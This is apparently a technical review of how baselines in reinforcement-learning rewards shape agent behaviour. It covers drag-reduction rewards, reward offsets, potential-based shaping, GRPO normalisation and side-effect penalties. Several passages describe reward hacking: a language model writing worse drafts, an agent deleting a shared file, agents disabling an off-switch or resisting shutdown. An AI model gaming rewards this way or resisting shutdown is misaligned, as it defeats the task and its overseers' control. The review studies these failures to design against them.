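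By Xia and colleagues' formula, the two jets at full strength would use nearly twice the power that stopping the shedding saves. At a tenth of full strength, they would use a thousandth of that power, or about 0.2% of the saving.

In this flow, then, rewarding low drag and rewarding low total power lead to nearly the same policy. Xia and colleagues still prefer the power reward, because engineers can measure an actuator's power directly and have no weight to tune. In Tonti and Vinuesa's channel, by contrast, the flow stays turbulent and the control has to keep working, so controllers with similar drag can use very different amounts of power.

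### Scores as a share of the possible reduction

Xia and colleagues report their results as a share of the reduction they consider possible:

η = (C_D0 − C_D)/(C_D0 − C_Db)

This score uses two reference drag coefficients. C_D0, about 1.45, is for the uncontrolled flow, and C_Db, 1.236, is for the steady flow without vortex shedding. C_Db comes from simulating only the upper half of the flow, with a mirror condition along the centre line that prevents alternate shedding, and doubling the drag. Reaching C_Db would give a score of 100% and a drag reduction of 14.8%.

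Rabault and colleagues used the same kind of half-flow simulation for their cylinder and found a steady drag coefficient of 2.93. Their controller removed 93% of the extra drag caused by vortex shedding.

| Controller | Share of possible reduction | Fall in drag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xia and colleagues, sensors in the wake | 101.96% | 15.0% |
| Xia and colleagues, sensors on the body, with memory | 97% | 14.3% |
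| Xia and colleagues, sensors on the body, no memory | 56% | 8.3% |
| Rabault and colleagues, cylinder | 93% | 8.0% |

The last two controllers reduce drag by about the same percentage, but the one on the square body removes 56% of the drag caused by shedding and the other removes 93%, because shedding causes a larger part of the square body's drag. This share is useful for judging how completely a controller has stopped the shedding, but the energy saved depends on the fall in total drag.

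A score of 101.96% corresponds to a drag coefficient of about 1.232, which is 0.3% below the steady value. A gap this small could easily come from comparing a simulation of the whole flow with one of half of it. The formula also allows scores above 100%, because C_Db is the drag of one particular flow rather than a proven minimum like the laminar limit on power in a duct, described in the last section. If Rabault and colleagues' lopsided policy reduced drag by 18% on their cylinder, it would score about 210%.

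### A baseline measured during training

In these simulations, the uncontrolled drag in the reward is a fixed number that the agent cannot affect. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, instead measured it repeatedly during training. They placed a simplified car model in a wind tunnel and trained a controller to move two flaps at its rear edges. Their reward was

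r = (**⟨F₀⟩_reset** − F)U − P_flap

where P_flap is the electrical power drawn by the flap motors. The baseline is the average drag during the reset period, when the flaps return to their neutral position between episodes. A fresh measurement has the advantage of following any slow drift in the tunnel or the force sensor.

At 15 metres per second, the trained controller reduced drag by 3.64%. The flaps used 15.8% of the power this saved, leaving a net saving of about 3.1%. The best of three earlier controllers, which engineers had designed from models of the wake, reduced drag by 2.0%. Zhang, Xia and colleagues correctly describe the new reduction as nearly twice as large. Drag was about 1.7% lower with the new controller than with the older one.

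These figures compare moving flaps with still ones. Still flaps already reduce drag by 6.67% compared with a model that has no flaps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues give a 10.31% reduction for moving flaps compared with no flaps, which is the sum of that 6.67% and the 3.64% for moving flaps compared with still ones. The two percentages have different baselines, so they should be compounded, not added, which gives about 10.1%.

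Measuring the baseline during training could let the agent increase its reward by raising the baseline. Suppose the true uncontrolled drag is 100 and the controller lowers it to 96. If the agent could leave the wake disturbed, so that drag averaged 102 during the reset, the apparent reduction would rise from 4 to 6 even though control had not improved. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report no such behaviour, and several features of their protocol make it unlikely.

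During each reset, the agent does not control the flaps, and the wake returns to its uncontrolled state while the computer updates the networks. Training took about four hours, including 300 episodes of 40 seconds each, which leaves roughly 8 seconds per reset. In that time, air at 15 metres per second travels more than 500 times the width of the model, so it should carry most disturbances away. But the wake switches between leaning left and right every few seconds, so an 8-second average would be a noisy baseline even if the agent had no effect on it.

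It also matters whether the reset measurement comes before or after the episode. If it comes before, only the previous episode can affect it. The learning algorithm stores each episode as a separate sequence, so it would give the agent little or no credit for rewards in the next one. If the measurement comes after, the agent's last actions could raise the baseline for their own episode, and the main protection would be that the wake recovers before the measurement.

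The 3.64% comes from a final test that does not depend on the reset measurements, so an inflated training reward could not have inflated it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran the tunnel for 10 minutes without control and then for 10 minutes with it, and averaged three such runs. The uncontrolled phase always came first, so drift could have affected the result, and reversing the order in some runs would check for that. A simple test for the loophole itself would be to plot reset drag over the 300 episodes. A baseline that rose during training would suggest that some of the reward came from a worse reference and not from lower drag.

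## When a baseline inside a reward changes the best policy

Most of the flow-control rewards in the last section use a fixed drag coefficient as the baseline. The wind-tunnel reward used drag measured between episodes, which the controller might have been able to raise. A baseline that the agent can influence often changes the best policy, whereas a constant baseline, or one that varies only with the state of the environment, leaves it unchanged under simple conditions.

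### Adding a constant at every step

A reward offset is a constant c added to the reward at every step. Over an episode of N steps, it adds

c(1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) = c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

to the return. If N is the same for every policy, every policy gains the same amount and their order does not change. The same is true of a continuing task, one that never ends, where every policy gains c/(1 − γ). *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this case in a few lines: the offset raises the value of every action in every state equally, so the agent's preferences between actions stay as they were.

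The argument fails when the agent can affect when the episode ends. Suppose each step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent can reach a goal in five steps and then receive 10, which ends the episode. Reaching the goal is worth

−(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁵ ≈ −4.9 + 9.5 = 4.6

Never finishing is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the best policy is to go to the goal. Adding 1.2 to the reward for each step, but not to the final reward, changes each step's reward from −1 to 0.2. Reaching the goal is then worth about 10.5, but never finishing is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

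The best policy changes at an offset of 1.1, however far away the goal is. Each step then gives a reward of 0.1, which adds up to 10 over an endless future with discounting, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. One remedy is to keep adding the offset after the episode ends, as if the agent stayed at the goal for ever. An offset of 1.2 then adds 120 to the return of both policies, giving 124.6 for reaching the goal and 20 for never reaching it.

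Subtracting a constant from every reward can also cause problems. *Reward Centering* (2024) describes a method that speeds up learning in continuing tasks by subtracting the average reward. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, the method would make every reward zero, and all policies would be equally good. The paper therefore does not recommend it for tasks with episodes. In a continuing task, adding or subtracting a constant cannot change the best policy, but it can change how quickly an agent finds that policy. In the paper's experiments on a queueing task, adding different constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards greatly changed how a standard learning algorithm behaved.

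Sometimes nobody chooses the constant, as can happen when a reward function is fitted to people's preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the reward can leave the fit equally good, so the data don't fix its value. If episodes vary in length, that value can determine whether the agent gets more reward by ending them or by prolonging them.

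A similar problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from a demonstrator's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared versions of this reward. When rewards were always positive, agents ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. Rewards that were always negative worked well if completing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways, agents used them, which shortened episodes but lowered the success rate.

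Language models are especially prone to this problem. Each action is usually the choice of one token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the model produces a special end token, so the length of an episode depends on the model's policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains. Adding a constant once to the score of each finished response doesn't change the best policy if there is no discounting, because every response receives it once. Adding a constant for every token favours longer responses if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

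A related problem arises in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trains a controller that can stop another model's reasoning and gives the controller a budget. If the reward penalised only overspending, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping the model before it had solved the question. The reward therefore also penalises a wrong answer that leaves part of the budget unused.

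### Subtracting a baseline from the update

A variance-reduction baseline never enters the reward. Policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters, the update for one action is

(G − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

where G is now the return and b(s) is the variance-reduction baseline, which may depend on the state but not on the action. On average, b(s) contributes nothing. Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π,

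Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for language models, where the state is the question plus the response so far.

A small example shows why variance-reduction baselines are useful. Take two equally likely actions with returns of 101 and 99, and a policy with one parameter, for which ∇log π is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the update is either 50.5 or −49.5. The average is 0.5, which correctly favours the first action, but an algorithm would need many samples to detect it. With a baseline of b = 100, the update is 0.5 whichever action the agent takes.

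If the algorithm subtracted each action's own return instead, 101 for the first and 99 for the second, both updates would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. This baseline depends on the action, so the proof no longer applies.

The baseline b(s) does not change the return, so it does not change the best policy, even when the agent decides when an episode ends. If a programmer moved the same number from the update into the reward at every step, the best policy could change.

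### Paying for progress

In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end, so designers add smaller payments for progress along the way. The natural baseline is the agent's own previous position. Let Φ(s), the potential, be a score for how promising a state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied payments of the form

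F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from state s to state s′. Over N steps, these payments add up to

Σ γ^k [γΦ(s_(k+1)) − Φ(s_k)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

with k running from 0 to N − 1. The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and both carry the same discount. Only the two ends remain. In a continuing task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first remaining term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

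Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates. Apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant, no other form of bonus calculated from single steps is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to overlook, but without it an agent can gain reward by leaving a state and coming back. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, then back again. If the added reward is the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives 10 and then loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so it gains 1 overall. With the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it receives 9 and then loses 10, which is also discounted to 9, so the net gain is 0.

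Leaving out the penalty for moving back has a much larger effect. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

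*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of states with a goal worth 100 at one end. Each step loses 1, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forwards then gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, it eventually collects more than any fixed prize. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

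Another safe-looking repair is to reward only improvements on the best score so far. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this for a language model's reasoning. It measures how probable the model finds the correct answer after each step, and rewards a step only if that probability is higher than after every previous step. Suppose a score goes from 20 to 50, back to 30 and up to 50 again. Rewarding every rise would give 50 points, while rewarding only new records gives 30. This removes the reward for loops, but the agent keeps its 30 points even if the score later collapses, so the reward still differs from a potential.

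### Where the episode stops

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can reverse an agent's choice. In his example, an agent at a state with potential 0 can step to one of two goals. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the shaping rewards included, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, solves this because the shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s_0) for every policy.

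Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For the offset of 1.2 in the example above, that potential is −120. If it rose to zero at the goal, as Grześ requires, the agent would receive a further 120 on arrival. The agent stays away from the goal because the plain offset leaves out this reward.

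Some designers revise the potential during training, for example as their estimate of each state's value improves. According to Bahrpeyma, this leaves the best policy unchanged only if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it arrived. Algorithms that reuse stored experience can break this condition, since a stored reward may have been computed from an earlier version of the potential.

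Designers of language-model agents may be tempted to reward good habits. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, train a small controller that tells a fixed language model when to retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. They prove that potential-based rewards would preserve the best policy, but that a bonus for an action such as checking can change it, because the controller may check unnecessarily. They reward only the quality of the final result. On 20 held-out customer-service tasks, quality rose by 18.2 percentage points compared with the original program, so the controller could learn useful habits without a bonus for them. The experiment did not include a version with bonuses, so it does not measure how much harm they would do.

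### Baselines the agent can make worse

The start state is a safe baseline because the agent has not yet acted when the episode begins. If the baseline is measured after the agent has acted, the agent can increase its reward by starting badly. The same incentive arises when the baseline is the score of a rival that the agent can hinder, or when the reward is a ratio whose denominator the agent controls. In the table, the agent in the right-hand column performs worse but receives more reward.

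| Reward | Agent that does the task well | Agent that worsens the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score minus own earlier score | 70 − 60 = 10 | 65 − 20 = 45 |
| Own score minus rival's score | 70 − 60 = 10 | 65 − 40 = 25 |
| Tasks solved divided by tasks attempted | 60/100 = 60% | 9/10 = 90% |

Training a language model to revise its own drafts can create the incentive in the table's first row. If the model writes both the draft and the revision, and the reward is the revision's score minus the draft's, the model can increase its reward by writing a worse draft, which leaves more room for improvement. Scoring only the revision removes this incentive, as does taking the draft from a fixed collection.

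A fixed reference answer can change the best policy if the reward records only whether the model's answer beat it, even though the reference cannot get worse. Suppose one writing style always produces answers that score 7, while another scores 10 on 60% of questions and 5 on the rest, for an average of 8.

| Reward | Steady style | Variable style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score minus a reference score of 6 | 1 | 2 |
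| Win rate against a reference that scores 6 | 100% | 60% |
| Average score minus a reference score of 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Win rate against a reference that scores 8 | 0% | 60% |

If the designer subtracts the reference score, the variable style stays ahead by one point whichever reference is used. With the win rate as the reward, the steady style does best against the weaker reference and worst against the stronger one. The reference is fixed in both cases, but the win rate ignores the size of the difference between scores, so the choice of reference decides which style training favours.

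### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Many developers train language models on problems with checkable answers by having the model answer each question several times. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares each answer with the others in its group. If the G answers to a question earn rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of answer i, the number that multiplies its update, is

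A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation.

The mean acts as a variance-reduction baseline. It includes R_i itself, so it depends on the action, which the proof above forbids. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that

R_i − μ = ((G − 1)/G) × (R_i − mean of the other rewards)

The mean of the other answers does not depend on answer i, so subtracting μ has the same average effect as a valid variance-reduction baseline, apart from a constant factor that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

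GRPO does not reward a model for answering badly to lower its baseline, the group's mean score, because each answer's update contains no credit for lowering the scores of the others. A model's average lead over its own mean score would be useless as an objective, because it is zero for every policy.

That protection depends on the answers being independent. Suppose four agents attempt the same programming task in a shared folder. If all four succeed, the mean reward is 1 and every agent's reward equals the mean. If one agent succeeds but also deletes a file the other three need, they fail and the mean falls to 0.25. The successful agent's reward is then 0.75 above the mean before the division by σ, so training would make the deletion more likely.

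Dividing by σ is more contentious. Liu and colleagues criticised it in 2025 because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where nearly all the answers receive the same reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a group of eight answers has σ = 0.33 when one is correct and σ = 0.5 when four are, so dividing by σ multiplies the advantages by about 3 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

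Dividing by σ makes the multiplier, but not the whole update, largest for questions the model has almost settled, although *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the whole update that way. Bay and Yearick prove that the update for a group is σ times the difference between its average correct and average wrong answer. For the same difference, the lopsided group therefore has 66% of the effect of the evenly split one. Without the division, the factor is σ² and the lopsided group has only 44% of the effect, so dividing by σ narrows the gap between the groups but does not reverse it.

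Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the objective. Let p be the chance of a correct answer to a question. In large groups, subtracting the mean alone raises the average of p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore multiplies the value of a small increase in p by 2 when p is 50% and by about 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%.

Suppose a model can end up with one of two policies. The first solves one question 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, for an average of 32.5%. The second solves them 50% and 12% of the time, for an average of 31%. The arcsine objective is 1.11 for the first policy and 1.14 for the second, so GRPO favours the less accurate one. If the model could learn to solve every question every time, maximising average accuracy and maximising the arcsine objective would lead to the same policy.

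Bay and Yearick estimated this effect from how often a language model solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems. Without division, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 13.9% of the total update. With division and very large groups, they would account for 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, division raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups for these problems had all eight answers right or all eight wrong, and a group with no spread contributes nothing.

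In the same simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 99% by the end, and the version without division raised it to 88%. But each question had its own parameter, so improving on one never lowered the solve rate on another, and the simulation could not test the trade-off in the two-policy example. Step size may also explain part of the difference, because at the same learning rate the update without division is at most half as large as GRPO's.

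Liu and colleagues call the extra weight a bias, and they are right if the aim is the highest average accuracy. A developer who cares more about very hard questions might want the extra weight, but could set it explicitly instead of getting it from a normalisation step.

Liu and colleagues also criticise GRPO for dividing the update for each answer by the answer's length, which the model controls directly. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which favours long wrong answers. They found the same kind of division in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm.

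Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions and uses a constant in place of the length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, probably because it removes the length division. Since both divisions were removed together, the experiment gives little evidence about how σ affects accuracy.

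### What to fix, log and keep out of reach

A designer can often fix the baseline before training starts. Yi and Song compare each run with the average for the same task in a stored set of past runs, which the controller cannot alter while it learns. However, this limits the controller to learning patterns that already occur in those runs. If the baseline is a frozen reference answer, the win rate no longer distinguishes good answers from better ones once the model beats the reference nearly every time. The designer can then replace the reference on a schedule the model does not control, and score the old and new policies against both references so that the change does not look like a loss of ability.

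The rules for ending an episode need as much attention as the reward for each step. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test in which an agent can either move between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. Running both takes little time and can reveal a wrong value for the final state before it affects a larger task.

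A training log should record the raw score, the baseline and the episode length separately. In the example with the rival, the reward rises from 10 to 25 while the agent's own score falls from 70 to 65, so anyone who logged only the reward would see only an improvement. If the reward is a ratio, the log should include the numerator and the denominator. For group-relative training, it helps to record the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward, since a flat training curve may mean that most questions have stopped contributing to training.

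The agent should not be able to choose which tasks count as attempted, act before the starting measurement, or write to files that a rival or another attempt depends on. If some of this is unavoidable, as when two programs share a machine, the designer can train on the raw score and report the comparison with the baseline separately.

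## Penalising side effects against a world without the agent

A side-effect penalty uses a baseline to measure how much an agent changed everything outside its task, rather than how well it did the task, as in the last section. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designer cannot list every object it should leave alone. The penalty therefore discourages any departure from a default state of the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a value for judging performance.

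At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β is a weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the weight with a vase and an omelette. Walking around a vase takes only a little longer, so a modest penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. An omelette requires broken eggs, and the reward for making it should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A strict ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette.

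### Three baselines and a vase

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it when they revised their paper.

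The starting state works well as a baseline if only the agent changes things. Otherwise the agent has a reason to prevent changes caused by people or natural processes, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. They give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer also eats the dish when the agent does nothing.

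But the inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo a useful action. In another of their examples, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 and the agent removes it at step 1. If the agent puts it back at step 2, it breaks at step 6. The distance is 1 at every step when the vase is broken in one world and intact in the other. The table gives the total penalty for each course of action. In the last column, the agent also simulates doing nothing from then on, and receives a penalty of 1 for any action that changes whether the vase ends up broken.

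| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Stepwise inaction, with simulated futures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it safe | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back | 15 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With β = 1 and the inaction baseline, an agent that has collected its reward scores 50 − 16 = 34 if it leaves the vase safe and 49 if it puts the vase back. The penalty continues for as long as the vase survives, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call the second choice offsetting.

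Stepwise inaction removes the agent's reason to put the vase back on the belt, but it doesn't penalise the agent for doing so unless the future is simulated. The vase is still intact when the agent returns it. By the time it breaks, doing nothing for one step would not have saved it, so the agent's earlier action has made the broken vase part of the baseline. With simulation, the agent receives a single penalty of 1 for saving the vase, at the moment it earns the reward, and another penalty of 1 if it puts the vase back.

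### Measuring the distance

A good baseline does not help if the distance measure is poor. One simple measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y as

R(x; y) = γ^N

with R = 0 if there is no route. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred.

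Relative reachability instead asks how many other states have become harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where n is the number of states. Suppose an agent has to push a box aside, and can push it either into a corner, where it will stay for ever, or into open space. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so both have an unreachability of 1. If the agent could reach all 100 states before and can reach 60 after the first push and 95 after the second, relative reachability charges 0.40 and 0.05.

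Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures the agent's ability to earn rewards other than its own. For a set of m auxiliary reward functions, the penalty is proportional to

(1/m) Σ_i |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|

where V_i is the most the agent could earn from a state under reward function i. The designer may have written the wrong objective, but an agent that can still pursue many objectives can probably still pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough in their tests.

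This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses because engineers may want to switch an agent off to correct it. An agent that hides from them can do far more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that the measure also penalises useful improvements.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Each world gives the agent an incentive to cause one kind of side effect. Every version in the table avoided wedging a crate in a corner in one world and bumping into a person in another, but the versions behaved differently in the other three.

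| Version of the penalty | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Does not stop a moving pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, with the starting state | no | yes | no |
| Same, with inaction from the start | yes | no | yes |
| Same, counting only losses | no | yes | yes |
| Same, without simulated futures | no | yes | yes |
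| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | no | no | yes |

The second, third and fourth rows each change only one part of the full method, so they are good evidence about what causes each failure. The version in the fifth row fails because of a delayed effect. If the agent waits for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so a single-step comparison gives disabling it a penalty of only 1. A comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used. The evidence is narrow, because the worlds were tiny, each contained one expected side effect, and the versions that simulated the future used a perfect model.

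Krakovna and colleagues combined all three baselines with several distance measures and found much the same pattern. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi. With inaction from the start, most measures led it to put the vase back. One exception was undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses, which does not penalise a reversible action such as lifting the vase off the belt, so the agent had no penalty to offset. In the box world, unreachability failed with every baseline, and the other two measures succeeded with every baseline.

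With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone under every penalty, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their penalties worked because disabling the switch is irreversible. The result evidently depends on implementation details as well as on which baseline is used.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They scored side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have formed without the agent. In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, an agent using attainable utility preservation caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty. An agent penalised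 for changing the starting state wandered and usually earned no reward.

In the three static tasks, the starting-state penalty did well on side effects. It beat attainable utility preservation on side effects in two of them, but earned less reward in all three. This is expected because, when nothing changes by itself, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same, so the agent was training on something close to the side-effect score. The two penalties also used different distance measures, so these experiments, unlike the grid worlds, do not isolate the effect of the baseline.

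### When undoing is the right thing to do

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want to use the same environment for another task later. They reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If a task would take n steps from the present state and n′ from the baseline state, the reward for it in a deterministic world is proportional to

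min(γ^n, γ^n′)

Because the reward is the minimum of γ^n and γ^n′, the agent gains nothing by keeping a task easier than it would have been by default. Without a baseline, the reward would be γ^n, and the agent would take the sushi to keep future tasks involving sushi possible. Relative reachability gives a penalty of γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′) for the same task. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent cannot influence γ^n′, so the two methods give the same incentives.

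In the experiments, the exact version without a baseline interfered with the sushi once per episode, while the exact version with a baseline never did. Both avoided every side effect in the three worlds small enough for exact calculation. A larger puzzle with three boxes required a neural-network approximation, which caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no such reward.

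This paper recommends inaction from the start over stepwise inaction, because undoing an earlier action is sometimes right. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With stepwise inaction and simulated futures, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door adds a penalty. With inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so closing the door avoids the penalty.

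Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is the purpose of the task or a by-product. A safe vase is the purpose of the conveyor-belt task, whereas an open door is only a means of getting to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest expressing this distinction in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every step at which the task remains done. Suppose the agent in the example above receives 3 for each step with an intact vase instead of 50 once. With inaction from the start as the baseline, leaving the vase safe is now worth 60 − 16 = 44, and putting it back is worth 15 − 1 = 14.

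Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this repair. A reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being switched off. They would instead use a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the finished state, forbid the agent to undo those, and let it undo everything else. They leave the problem open for tasks without such a state.

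Another option is to keep the single reward but restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) describes this for tasks with infrequent rewards in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the new baseline contains a safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would incur a penalty of 15 and leaving it alone would incur none.

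### An agent already at the wheel

All of these methods assume that doing nothing is a sensible default, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues object that a program driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. Stepwise inaction is the most exposed to this problem, since it compares each action with letting go of the controls at that moment. Inaction from the start has the same problem if the program took over a car that was already moving.

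Krakovna and colleagues had noted a version of this problem in their first paper. On a winding road the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. Vika's post adds the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light. Since the car keeps rolling by default, the agent gets no further penalty for running the light and hitting a pedestrian, and might well be penalised for braking.

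One reply is that the baseline is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause, not to be safe. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe it as what happens by default. If a person would have knocked over a vase with no agent in the room, the broken vase is not the agent's side effect. This reply works well for the robot in a room but is much weaker for the car, because someone has put the agent in charge of preventing the crash. If the penalty treats the crash as normal, only the task reward gives the agent a reason to prevent it.

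The other reply is to choose a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy as the default. Both approaches require someone to specify normal conduct for each kind of job, which is part of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

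Even where doing nothing is safe, its result can be hard to predict. In a chaotic environment, any movement eventually makes the world very different from the baseline, so the agent is penalised heavily for everything it does and may stop acting. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two specific histories. In 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

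Krakovna and colleagues want almost the opposite when chance is involved. If there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and break the vase, they want the agent to accept the broken vase in those cases and protect it in the other 90%. This requires comparing each history with one in which the same chance events occurred. A programmer can easily do that in a simulator by reusing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it elsewhere.

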